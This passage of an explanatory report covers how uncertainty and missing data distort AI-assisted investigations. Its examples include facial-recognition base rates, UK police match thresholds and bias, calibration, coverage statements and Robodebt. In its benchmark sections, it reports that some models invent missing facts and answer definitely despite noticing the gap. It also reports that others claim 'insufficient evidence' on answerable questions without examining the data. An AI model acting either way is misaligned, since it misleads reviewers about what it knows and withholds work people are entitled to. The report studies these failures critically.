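The likelihood ratio gives the same result. A match is 0.9 / (1/1,000,000) = 900,000 times as likely for the burglar as for somebody else. But before the search, each person on file had only a 1 in 32 million chance of being the burglar (a half divided among 16 million), so the odds after a match are 900,000 / 32,000,000 = 0.028, which is a probability of 2.7 per cent. A prosecutor could truthfully tell a jury that an innocent person would match only one time in a million, yet on this evidence alone the defendant would have a 97 per cent chance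 of being innocent. Lawyers call it the prosecutor's fallacy to mistake the first figure for the chance that the defendant is innocent.

The base rate makes the difference. If detectives already had a shortlist of ten suspects, again with a 50 per cent chance that the burglar was among them, the software would produce only 0.00001 false candidates on average, and a match would be close to conclusive. (This assumes that the detectives didn't draw up the shortlist by looking for people who resemble the burglar.)

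A false positive rate also depends on its denominator. POST puts the rate for the Metropolitan Police's live cameras at 0.0003 per cent, presumably of all the faces scanned. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know what share of alerts are false. Ten of the 2,077 alerts were, which is about 0.5 per cent, or more than a thousand times as high.

### Ranking, picture quality and published error rates

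The 3 per cent is an average over the whole list, but the software ranks the candidates. In tests for the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), Cognitec's software searched about 180,000 custody photographs for people who were among them, and ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. If the invented search ranked candidates equally well, the top candidate would be the burglar about 45 per cent of the time, and the others would almost never be. However good the ranking, the top candidate cannot be more than 50 per cent likely to be the burglar, because there is only a 50 per cent chance that the burglar is on file.

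The National Physical Laboratory's pictures were also much better than most pictures of burglars. They showed 401 volunteers, recruited from acting and extras agencies and the police cadets, in focus and with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Blur can lower the true match's score to the level of the lookalikes' scores, moving him down the list or off it. The laboratory warns that users may have to adjust the threshold to the quality of their images. It also found that the software sometimes searched for a small second face in the background, an error a reviewer can check for by eye.

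The laboratory's results can replace most of the invented error rates. The laboratory ran another 3,914 searches for people who were not on file and counted how often the software still produced a candidate above the threshold. The second and third columns of the table below show its measurements. The last two show rough estimates for a database of 16 million, still assuming a 50 per cent chance that the culprit is on file.

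| Threshold | People on file whom the search found | Searches for people not on file that produced a candidate | Estimated false candidates per search of 16 million | Estimated share of candidates who are the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | too few to estimate | not estimated |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 2.4 | 17% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 12 | 4% |
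| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 35 | 1% |

The estimates come from converting the share of searches with a false candidate, F, into the average number of false candidates per search, −ln(1 − F), and multiplying that by 16,000,000/180,000. This assumes that every face is equally likely to attract false matches, but the laboratory's own results show otherwise. The 73 per cent is especially uncertain because it is based on a rounded figure, 0.2 per cent. Finding no false matches in 3,914 searches at 0.90 also doesn't mean there would be none in a database almost ninety times the size.

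Even so, the table shows that an officer learns little from being told that somebody "matched". Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 finds only another 1.6 per cent of the people on file, but the share of candidates who are the culprit falls from about three in four to one in six. The invented rate of one false match per million corresponds to a threshold of about 0.74.

### Raising and lowering the police threshold

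The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs (Home Office, *Summary*, 2025). The laboratory tested the software that searches them, and the errors were very unevenly distributed.

| Group | Searches for people not on file that produced a candidate, at 0.80 | People on file whom the search found, at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| White women | 0.1% | 92.1% |
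| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |

At 0.90 the software produced no false matches, so the high setting removes that unfairness. It introduces a smaller one, because the software then finds 98 per cent of the Asian people who are on file, 91 per cent of the white people and 87 per cent of the Black people. A missed match mostly harms the victims of whoever gets away, while a false match harms somebody whose photograph is on file and who resembles the suspect, usually a person of the same sex and ethnicity.

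The laboratory also calculated who the false top candidates would be if the people police searched for had the same demographic mix as the people they arrest. White men made up about 69 per cent of the arrests it used but only 29 per cent of the false top candidates at a threshold of 0.70. Asian men made up 7 per cent of the arrests but 27 per cent of the false candidates, and Black women made up 1 per cent of the arrests but 9 per cent of the false candidates. These shares won't exactly match those in real searches because the test database held equal numbers from each group, which no real custody database does.

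Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, draw on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces. They write that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and that the NPCC had the threshold raised. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed the change the following month. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, drawing on the police inspectorate, reports that the NPCC told chief constables of the increase in November and lowered the threshold later that month. In both accounts, the higher threshold lasted only a short time.

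While the change lasted, the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Police ran about 21,000 searches a month in 2024, so roughly 9,000 more a month would have produced no potential match. The NPCC documents describe "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness", but also record that the change greatly reduced the bias.

It isn't clear how many of the lost leads were true matches. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 per cent of the true matches, which would suggest that most of the lost leads were false. But CCTV pictures produce lower scores than the laboratory's portraits, so the higher threshold may have rejected many true matches too. Biometric Update reports that both true and false matches fell, but not by how much. The 56 and 14 per cent figures count searches that returned anybody, whether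 or not it was the right person, so they don't show how many true matches were lost. Following up a few hundred of the lost leads to see who they were would have helped more.

Wilding and Boffey say that the Home Office and the NPCC refused to disclose the current threshold. The Home Office says that the operational setting returns the true match in over 99 per cent of searches when the person is on file. The laboratory's results suggest that this setting is a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where false matches are frequent and unequal. This is an inference, and the reviewer of a face match should be told the threshold.

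Wilding and Boffey report that, at certain settings, the software produced false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. The rates were 9.9 and 0.1 per cent, a ratio of 99. The gap is certainly large, but the ratio is imprecise because the laboratory's margin of error on the white women's rate is as large as the rate itself. A single extra false match among white women could have halved the ratio.

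The Home Office says the replacement software can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. Biometric Update reports that in the laboratory's tests, the software found everyone on file and made no false matches at thresholds between 3052 and 3981. Cognitec's version dates from 2020, and Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the company has updated it several times since, so some of the trouble came from using an old version.

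### Checking a stated confidence against results

To measure calibration, an evaluator collects conclusions already known to be right or wrong, groups them by stated confidence, and compares each group's confidence with the share that were right. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error: ECE = Σ (n/N) × |share right − stated confidence|, where n is the number of conclusions in a group and N is the total.

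Suppose the company in the contracts case runs its tool on old investigations whose facts are now known. The tool makes 100 claims at 95 per cent confidence, of which 80 are right, and 100 claims at 70 per cent, of which 66 are right. The error, averaged over all the claims, is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.095, or 9.5 percentage points. Most of it comes from the 95 per cent claims, which a busy reviewer would accept without checking.

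A tool can have a low calibration error and still not help anyone decide which claims to check. Since 146 of the 200 claims are right, a tool that printed "73 per cent" beside every one of them would have a calibration error of zero. The Brier score also reflects how well a tool separates right claims from wrong ones. It is the average of (stated confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower is better. The company's tool scores 0.204 and the "73 per cent" tool 0.197, because the company's tool's overconfidence raised its score by more than sorting the claims lowered it. Relabelling the two groups as 80 and 66 per cent would improve the score to 0.192 without any change to the model.

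The relabelling only holds for cases like the old ones. If everyone investigated in the old cases turned out to be guilty, the new percentages will be too high for a manager reported by a jealous colleague. None of this can account for messages that nobody collected.

A tool can also be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated for some people. Suppose it gives 80 per cent confidence to 100 claims from English messages, of which 90 are right, and to 100 claims from translated messages, of which 70 are right. Overall, 80 per cent of the claims are right, which matches the stated confidence, but staff who write in other languages face three times as many false claims. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, point out that developers rarely check a model's calibration, let alone check it for separate groups, and that neural networks can be accurate and still badly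 calibrated.

Language models add a difficulty because readers have to interpret their prose. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues collected 240 model responses to decision problems, many of them naval, such as whether an approaching object was a ship or whether to engage a hostile one. Three to five people rated each response on five-point scales. On average, they found the responses fairly plausible and saw little uncertainty in them. Despite this, they gave a low rating for how openly the responses set out their sources and assumptions, which is a concern for anyone who reviews conclusions by reading them.

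The raters also disagreed about how uncertain a given response sounded. Nias and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. It was 0.04 for perceived uncertainty and no higher than 0.23 for anything else they measured. They think the wording of the responses was ambiguous, but confusing rating instructions could have had the same effect, and the paper's own labels for uncertainty and plausibility are inconsistent. Pairs of raters who had several responses in common also agreed much better on uncertainty. The study did not check whether the responses were correct, so it can't show whether readers trusted the wrong ones. On that question, Nias and colleagues rely on earlier research, including work from 2021 that found persistent gaps between models' confidence and their accuracy. Models have changed a lot since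 then, but a reviewer still has no grounds to treat "high confidence" as a probability unless somebody has tested that model, with that prompt, on similar material.

### Ways of telling the reviewer

The simplest option is to print a tested probability, if one exists. A number is easy to compare and to check later, and it makes the tool's claim specific. But people read numbers in ways that designers didn't intend. In Stewart and Kukucka's experiment with robbers' faces, random similarity scores changed how alike people thought two faces were but had no real effect on whom they picked. This suggests that people would also have ignored a genuine score when making their choice.

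Words are easier to read than numbers, but people interpret them differently. One manager may take "likely" to mean just over a 50% chance and another 90%. The UK intelligence community's probability yardstick and US Intelligence Community Directive 203 address this by assigning set phrases to ranges of probability. A fixed scale works when an analyst chooses the phrase with the scale in mind, but a language model may write "likely" because analysts often do. A company that wants its tool to follow a scale should therefore have software choose the phrase from the measured success rate. Each claim also needs its own rating, unlike in the contracts case, where a single "high confidence" covered several claims.

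A range shows how much testing an accuracy figure is based on. If a tool was right on 45 of 50 similar claims, the best estimate of its accuracy is 90 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78 to 97 per cent. For a tool that was right on 4,500 of 5,000, the range shrinks to about 89 to 91 per cent. A reviewer who sees only "90 per cent" can't tell the two tools apart. However, a reviewer who sees the range may pick the end that suits her, which is easy to do if she already suspects A.

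The last option is to give the reviewer several answers. A face search does this when it returns a list of candidates, and a text tool could show "A excluded a rival to help the supplier" beside "A excluded a rival because its certificate had lapsed". Some statistical methods can choose the set so that it contains the right answer in, say, 95 per cent of cases, provided that new cases resemble the test cases. An ordinary candidate list has no such guarantee. It needs to include "none of these" as a choice, and even then it may not help much. When White and colleagues tested students with eight faces and that option, the students were right less than half the time.

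Telling reviewers about uncertainty can fail to help them even when the information is good. Sargeant and colleagues review research in which people struggled to interpret uncertainty and sometimes made worse decisions when told about it.

Their own paper compares two more forceful designs. In the first, called selective abstention, the system withholds a prediction when its uncertainty is too high, and the human decides unaided. In the second, called selective friction, the human sees every prediction, and the uncertain ones carry a yellow flag. They measure uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p. For a yes-or-no question, H is 0 when the model gives one answer a probability of 100 per cent and 1 when it gives each answer 50 per cent. A cut-off of 0.72 would withhold or flag every prediction with a probability between 20 and 80 per cent.

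Both designs affect some groups more than others, because a model tends to be less certain about groups that are rare in its training data and so withholds or flags more of their cases. In the loan example, one of the paper's two, these applicants wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could amount to unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010. They also argue that flagging is easier to defend than withholding because the human still sees the prediction, but they leave open whether flags lead to better decisions. Their legal analysis covers hypothetical systems, and they did not test either design.

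It also needs some adjusting for investigations. A loan applicant wants an answer, while a suspect may be better off without one. If the contracts tool withheld its uncertain claims about staff who write in Polish, those staff might escape some false accusations, but they would also lose any uncertain claim that cleared them. Flagging these claims seems the better choice here as well, mainly because the reviewer can see how often the flag appears and on whose messages. It would also suit the investigator in Nowack and colleagues' study who said he would rather see when the tool's confidence was low.

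### From the tool to the warrant

However well the tool's output conveys uncertainty, other people will rewrite the result. Lungu and Johnson, two University of Virginia researchers, describe the case of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman whom police arrested at gunpoint while she was looking after her four grandchildren. Facial recognition software had wrongly linked her to frauds in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She spent more than five months in jail before her release on Christmas Eve 2025. "AI systems produce probabilities, and people treat them as certainties," they write. A face search, however, produces a similarity score, which is not a probability.

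Official caveats tend to be in places where the decision-maker isn't looking. The Home Office says that results from the Police National Database are intelligence, not evidence, and that investigators must always look for corroboration. According to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, inspectors found in 2026 that some investigators didn't know this. In Detroit, where three misidentifications led to arrests and lawsuits, police rules forbid arrests based on a match alone. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* notes that such rules only work if officers follow them, which they haven't always done.

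The wording could change like this in the invented burglary, where the search returned 16 people, with a Mr B at the top.

| Document (invented) | Wording | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's output | "Candidate 1 of 16. Similarity 0.83. Threshold 0.74. Image quality low." | |
| Operator's note | "Candidate 1 is a possible match. Intelligence only." | The other 15 candidates and the poor picture have gone |
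| Briefing | "Facial recognition gives an 83 per cent match to Mr B." | The score has become a probability, and "intelligence only" has gone |
| Warrant application | "Police have identified the burglar as Mr B." | The software has gone too |

The operator included a warning, but she put it in a separate sentence, which the next writer could remove without affecting the rest. She also wrote "possible match" without saying how likely the match was, and the only number available to a reader who wondered was 0.83.

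People are more likely to keep a caveat if the sentence makes no sense without it. The operator could write: "A search of 16 million people found 16 who look like the man in a blurred CCTV picture, and Mr B looks most like him. The burglar may not be any of the 16. Nothing else yet connects Mr B with the burglary." Someone in a hurry may cut the last two sentences, but the first still describes only a resemblance, and a magistrate would probably ask what other evidence the police have. The note avoids the words "match" and "identified". It also leaves out the similarity score, which stays in the case file with the threshold and the software version for anyone who needs to check them.

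An agency would have to test this proposed wording. In the contracts case, the reviewer could also replace "high confidence" with "A told a buyer to leave a rival out of the second tender, and the buyer mentioned that the rival's safety certificate had lapsed. We have found no message in which A influenced the award of the first contract." The board may find that less satisfying than a percentage, but it can see what to ask for next, starting with the certificate.

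## Finding out what the AI did not see

The reviewer in the invented case might tell the board, "We have found no message in which A influenced the award of the first contract." This would be good evidence that A had no influence if somebody had read everything he wrote in the months before the award, but no evidence at all if the company's copy of his mailbox began the week after. The tool's conclusion that nobody else took part also depends on what was searched, and the gap is larger, because the conclusion covers the 196,000 messages that the tool set aside and every conversation that the company never collected.

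### Where data go missing

A message can drop out at any of six points between the person who wrote it and the reviewer who reads the tool's report.

| What went wrong | Example from the invented case | Signal the system should give | What the reviewer can check without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never collected | Managers' phones | A list of known sources, including those nobody collected | Ask staff how they talk to suppliers |
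| Collected but not loaded | A mailbox left on a drive | Items received and items loaded, for each person and month | Compare the two counts, and look for people or weeks with no messages |
| Loaded but unreadable | Scanned invoices, voice notes | A list of failed files with reasons | Look for files with no extracted text and open a few |
| Not retrieved | A message that calls a bribe "the holiday" | The query, the cut-off and the number of items below it | Read a sample of the unmarked messages |
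| Dropped from the summary | The buyer's reply about the safety certificate | A list of relevant items that the summary doesn't cite | Read the whole thread |
| Filled in by an estimate | A date for an undated meeting | A mark on every value that the system inferred | Ask for the source item behind each date, amount and name |

The software has no record of phones it was never given, so somebody who knows the company has to list the possible sources. The collected messages can also help show what is missing. "I'll ring you" suggests that a conversation continued by phone. An email reply usually carries the identifier of the message it answers, so a program can list the messages that people replied to but that aren't in the collection.

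A gap in the records can look like a change in behaviour. If the company switched to new chat software in March, A's messages to the supplier might stop in March, and the tool might report that he had become careful. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarthRecord*, tested AI agents on a similar problem. They gave twelve models decades of satellite data and asked how the land had changed. For 22 questions, they altered the data from one satellite, in most cases by scaling its readings by up to 20 per cent from 2018 onwards. The agents could have detected every alteration by comparing that satellite with others. But 53.5 per cent of the answers that had been right became wrong and followed the altered data, and in the failed runs the agents rarely attributed the change to the instrument. The reviewer can make a similar comparison by checking whether the messages of A's colleagues stopped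 in the same week.

Whether a failed retrieval matters depends on what the investigator wants to show. Calder and colleagues give the example of a police search of video for a "person on a bicycle" that misses some relevant frames. They point out that this may do little harm if officers would need weeks to search the footage by hand, because some frames are better than none. That is true if the officers want to find a cyclist, but if they want to show that no cyclist passed, the missed frames could contain the evidence that one did.

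Omissions from summaries and statements are harder to notice. A model's safeguards may remove swearing, and Calder and colleagues warn that a badly designed prompt could also make a summary omit intelligence. Spotting an omission from a witness statement depends partly on what the interviewer and the witness remember. Calder and colleagues add that people also leave things out of statements when they don't use AI.

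Sometimes the system fills a gap in the source material with details of its own. The Hertfordshire tool that gave a woman "average height and brown hair" supplied a description where the interview had none. Medical note-taking software has made worse additions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of three commercial products that turn consultations into notes. Two of the three recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations, because the software had rewritten what patients said about themselves as the doctor's observations. A reader of the note would have no reason to ask for an examination that seemed to have happened.

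### Robodebt and the missing fortnights

An estimate can do great harm even when the arithmetic is right. From 2015 the Australian government tried to recover overpaid social security by comparing the income recipients had declared with their tax records. Recipients' entitlement depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax records gave totals for longer periods, often a whole year. Where the benefits agency had no fortnightly figures, the scheme, which became known as Robodebt, spread the total evenly and treated the average as what the person had earned each fortnight.

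Suppose a woman worked for half the year at A$2,000 a fortnight, and earned nothing while claiming benefits for the other half. Her income for the year was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight, an amount she did not earn in any of the 26 fortnights. Although the annual total is correct, the scheme would attribute A$1,000 to each of the 13 fortnights for which she had truthfully declared no income, and she would appear to owe money.

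The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not fit social security law. Recipients also had to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The government unlawfully raised debts against more than 400,000 people.

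Robodebt was automation without machine learning, and its harmful step was a division that substituted an estimate for a record. A language model can make the same kind of substitution inside a sentence, where it is harder to see. If the contracts tool writes that A met the supplier "in early May", the reviewer can't tell whether the date came from a calendar entry or the model chose one that suited the story. She could tell if the tool marked the date with "estimated from", but that helps only if she is allowed to refuse to treat the estimate as a record.

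### A coverage statement for the contracts case

A coverage statement lists which data the tool searched, which it did not search, and which it could not read. The software can supply most of the counts, but a person has to list any relevant data that nobody collected. A statement for the invented case might look like this.

| Material (invented) | Status | Result or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Email of A and 11 colleagues in purchasing since January 2024: 168,000 messages | Searched | 3,700 marked as relevant |
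| Company chat of the same 12 people: 32,000 messages | Searched | 300 marked as relevant |
| Manager B's 212 emails to the supplier (included in the first row) | Searched and found nothing | None marked as relevant |
| 1,900 scanned or password-protected attachments | Could not be read | The software extracted no text |
| 640 voice notes | Could not be read | Nobody transcribed them |
| The finance director's mailbox | Not searched | Collected, but nobody loaded it |
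| Email from before January 2024 | Not searched | The company had deleted it |
| Managers' phones | Not searched | Never collected |

Suppose the company awarded the first contract in November 2023. The board then learns that there is no message about A's part in it because the email from that month no longer exists. In its original report, the tool stated "high confidence" about all three contracts and did not indicate that any email was missing.

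"Searched and found nothing" is a result, and its value depends on the quality of the search. Items marked "not searched" or "could not be read" still need work. Someone has to load the finance director's mailbox, ask whether a backup of the deleted email survives, find the passwords and listen to the voice notes. If the report puts all of this under "no evidence found", nobody will do that work, because the phrase makes it sound finished.

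The claim that nobody else took part would then read: "In the email and chat of 12 purchasing staff since January 2024, the tool marked no message suggesting that anyone but A took part. It has not searched any phone, the finance director's mailbox or earlier email, and it could not read 2,540 attachments and voice notes." This wording is clumsy, but it is hard to summarize as clearing everyone else.

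### Testing the discarded messages

The coverage statement shows what the tool searched but not how well. To estimate that, the reviewer can read a random sample of the messages the tool discarded. Lawyers who search large document collections for litigation call this an elusion test.

Suppose she reads 1,500 of the 196,000 unmarked messages and finds 6 relevant ones. Suppose also that reviewers have read all 4,000 marked messages and found 3,200 of them relevant. Recall, the share of all relevant messages that the search found, follows in three steps:

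- share of unmarked messages that are relevant: 6 / 1,500 = 0.4 per cent
- relevant messages missed: 0.004 × 196,000 = 784
- recall: 3,200 / (3,200 + 784) = 80 per cent

(The share of marked messages that are relevant is also 80 per cent here, by coincidence. That figure is called precision, and it measures false alarms.)

Six messages are too few for a precise estimate, and another sample of 1,500 might easily contain three or ten. The 95 per cent interval for the share of relevant messages in the discarded pile runs from about 0.15 to 0.87 per cent. That means about 290 to 1,700 missed messages, and a recall between 92 and 65 per cent. If she read 6,000 messages and found 24 relevant ones, the estimated recall would still be 80 per cent, but the interval would shrink to roughly 73 to 86 per cent.

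She should also look at what the six messages have in common. If four of them are in Polish, the tool probably has trouble with Polish, and if two mention "the holiday", she has a new word to search for.

A pile may contain relevant messages even if a sample from it has none. As with the sample of marked messages, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the share of relevant messages, at 95 per cent confidence, by dividing three by the sample size. Here that is 3/1,500, or 0.2 per cent, so up to 392 of the 196,000 messages could be relevant, and recall could be as low as 89 per cent.

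That might be good enough for understanding how the company awards contracts, but it can't settle whether anyone else took part, because a single message could show that someone did. A random sample of 1,500 has a 0.8 per cent chance of including any particular message. The reviewer would have to read 95 per cent of the pile to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. She would do better to spend some of her time on a targeted search, starting with other managers who dealt with the supplier and the weeks before each award.

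The elusion test also cannot detect anything outside the pile she samples from. If A's phone, which nobody collected, holds another 500 relevant messages, the search has found 3,200 out of 4,484, or 71 per cent. The test will still give about 80 per cent however many messages she reads, because the messages on that phone cannot appear in the sample.

### When silence is evidence

Finding nothing can still be evidence, and its strength depends on the likelihood ratio. For manager B, this is P(no message found | B took part) / P(no message found | B did not take part). The closer the ratio is to 1, the weaker the evidence.

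Suppose the company thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B took part. It also thinks that an accomplice would have had a 60 per cent chance of writing something incriminating in company messages, and that the tool would have marked it 80 per cent of the time. If B is guilty, the chance that the tool marks nothing is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52. If B is innocent, the chance is perhaps 0.95, allowing for false alarms. The ratio of the two, 0.52 / 0.95 = 0.55, lowers the chance that B took part from 20 to 12 per cent.

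If nobody had loaded B's mailbox and his messages appeared nowhere else, the tool would have found nothing whether he was guilty or innocent. The ratio would be 1 and the suspicion would stay at 20 per cent. The reviewer therefore needs the coverage statement to know whether an empty result is evidence. Suppose instead that the purchasing system cannot issue a contract without recording who approved it. If B had approved one, his name would almost certainly be in the log, so its absence is strong evidence that he didn't, though not that he never helped A in some other way.

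"Nobody else took part" is harder to support than a claim about B alone, because it has to be true of everyone. Even if the silence lowered the chance of involvement to 2 per cent for each of A's 11 colleagues, there would still be about a 20 per cent chance that at least one of them took part (1 − 0.98^11, if their chances are independent). This figure excludes the finance director and everybody else in the company.

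Computer scientists call a source "closed" if a missing fact counts as false and "open" if it counts as unknown. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested whether language models can distinguish the two. In one case, the model has to decide whether a software service may go live when it has passed its tests but the record contains no deployment approval. The answer is no if the list of services allowed to go live is complete, and unknown otherwise. The facts are the same in every version of the case, and the prompt states which kinds of fact are complete.

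The hardest version declares the records complete for some kinds of fact and leaves the rest open, and most companies' files are similarly mixed. DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5 were always right when the missing fact was one of the open kinds. They were right only 50 to 62 per cent of the time when it was one of the complete kinds, often because they still answered "unknown". Llama 4 Scout was right less than 5 per cent of the time on the complete kinds and about half the time on the open ones. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly everything right, so the questions could be answered.

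Too much caution harms the people under suspicion. A tool that made this mistake would leave B under suspicion of approving a contract even after the log had ruled that out. In a version of the test that required the models to choose an action, five of the six asked for more information in 21 to 46 per cent of the cases that the record already settled. Those models had information about which records were complete, but in the contracts case the reviewer has to ask whoever runs the purchasing system whether anyone can bypass the log.

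### Why omissions are hard to notice

A reviewer can look up a false statement, but to notice an omission she has to think of the missing item herself. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* that finding what a list lacks is the same task as writing the list. They planted errors in answer keys and asked language models to review the keys. The models caught wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. In one comparison, the detection rate for omissions was only 9 per cent after subtracting false alarms, with a margin of error that included zero.

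There is less evidence about people. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues describe, doctors reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing planted errors. They caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions, and a similar share of the factual errors. People also leave out a lot when they write summaries themselves. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with the transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger of the two collections of notes, 56 per cent of the discrepancies were missing facts. Counting missing facts as discrepancies is a harsh standard, since a doctor may leave something out of a short note on purpose.

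*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models an easier task than either of these. Each model received a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers removed, and had to list what was missing. The researchers scored the lists by F1, which combines the share of missing items a model found with the share of its answers that were right. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71 out of 100. No model scored above 40 on changes to computer code. When the researchers inserted lines instead of removing them, each of the three models they tested scored at least 86.

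Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that links each piece of text to other pieces. A gap contains no text to link to. Scores rose by 35.7 per cent on average when the researchers put a marker where each missing line had been, which supports this explanation. The models are old now, but the leaderboard on the AbsenceBench website still has the same ones at the top. An ordinary file-comparison program would have found every missing line. A reviewer who has two versions of a document, or two counts that ought to agree, should compare them with that kind of program instead of asking a language model.

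A program can't compare a transcript with a summary that uses different words, however, and investigators usually need that comparison. Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of an AI checker on it, using 500 pairs of clinical notes. Each pair consisted of a sound note and the same note with one error, and the checkers read the transcript and assessed the note. When the error was added or altered text, they scored the flawed note below the sound one 79 to 94 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. When the error was an omission, they did so only 50 to 63 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50. Rewording the instructions or averaging several attempts didn't produce a usable detector.

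The models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One such method caught 25 per cent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the complete ones. Another caught 37 per cent and wrongly flagged 6 per cent. Both usually failed when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere. Fox works for a company that evaluates AI systems. The eight basic checkers were not allowed step-by-step reasoning, which the paper defends as normal practice for reasons of cost. The models might do better with more time to reason. A checker from Google's Gemini family caught about 20 per cent of the omissions at a low false-alarm rate, even without a list. *One note in three* (2026), the companion study of the three commercial products, presents both list-based methods as only a partial answer.

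A human reviewer can use the same method. Before reading the tool's summary of a tender, she could write down what a full account would contain: who set the requirements, who bid, who left the shortlist and why, who scored the bids, and who objected. She would then notice that the summary gives no reason for the rival's exclusion, and look for one. Police already have lists like this, because each offence has set points that the prosecution must prove. Calder and colleagues suggest that language models are likely to be used to identify the points a witness statement has not covered. A tool that did this could work from the list for the offence.

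### Models that answer anyway

An AI system can also abstain from answering when the data can't support a conclusion. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with human oversight, where an overseer sees the machine's answer before accepting or rejecting it. Abstention only protects the reviewer if the system detects that something is missing.

Many models from before 2025 didn't say when they lacked the information to answer a question. For *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. A typical one gives the dose of a drug for a dog in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. None of the 20 models tested did well on every kind of question, and larger models did barely better than small ones. Training models to reason step by step reduced their abstention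 by 24 per cent on average. Some of these models expressed doubt in their reasoning, then made up the missing information and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but often fail to decline it.

Related work examines whether the documents a model receives contain enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (2024) classifies documents as sufficient or insufficient, and answers as correct, declined or invented. According to the summary of its findings in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), large models given insufficient documents tended to answer wrongly instead of declining. They were also often right without sufficient documents, because they answered from memory. These correct answers are also a concern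 for investigators, because an answer from memory has no source item in the case.

Results on legal questions were similarly mixed. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), GPT-4o recognised that evidence was missing in 72 per cent of cases with incomplete material, and Qwen3-32B did so in 54 per cent. GPT-4o also declined to answer 13 per cent of the questions for which it had everything it needed.

Newer models are much better at declining to answer when the evidence is insufficient, at least on satellite data. Zhang and colleagues included 12 questions about periods with too few clear images and asked each model each question three times. Models could answer "insufficient evidence" to any question in the test. Ten of the twelve models gave that answer in at least 30 of their 36 runs on these questions. GPT-6 Astra gave it in all 36, Claude Opus 5.5 in 35, and Gemini 3 Flash in only five.

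Some of the models that did best also declined questions they could have answered. On 41 questions that required mapping land from images, GPT-6 Astra and two other OpenAI models answered "insufficient evidence" in 46 to 67 per cent of their runs, mostly without looking at any images. When they did answer these questions, they were right 85 to 98 per cent of the time. A reviewer who reads "insufficient evidence" therefore has to check what the tool opened, because it may not have searched the evidence at all. The missing satellite images were also fairly easy to detect, since a model could count the images it had. Counting would not reveal missing messages from a phone the model didn't know existed.

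### If every conclusion carries a warning

Every investigation lacks some data, so a system that reports every gap will put a warning on every conclusion. Investigators will soon click past the warnings, including the one about the finance director's mailbox. This is a serious objection to much of the advice above, and detecting gaps more accurately answers only part of it.

The results from Fox and colleagues show how much a checker's accuracy matters. A simple checker that gave a yes-or-no answer on whether anything was missing flagged 40 per cent of incomplete notes and 32 per cent of complete ones. If 100 out of 1,000 summaries omitted something important, a checker with those rates would raise about 330 warnings, of which about 40 would be right, and a sensible reviewer would soon start ignoring them. The more cautious of the two list-based methods would raise about 49 warnings, half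 of them right, and each would name the fact that was supposedly missing. The reviewer could check those in an afternoon. But about 75 incomplete summaries would get no warning, and she might trust them more because others had been flagged.

A second reply is to show a gap only beside the claims it could change. A reviewer reading that the supplier won three contracts doesn't need a warning about the 640 unsearched voice notes, because signed contracts prove it. The voice notes do matter to the claim that "nobody else took part". Instead of adding a warning there, the system could withhold the claim while any known source remains unsearched, and print the narrower sentence about the 12 purchasing staff. The limit would then be part of the sentence, so a reviewer couldn't click past it.

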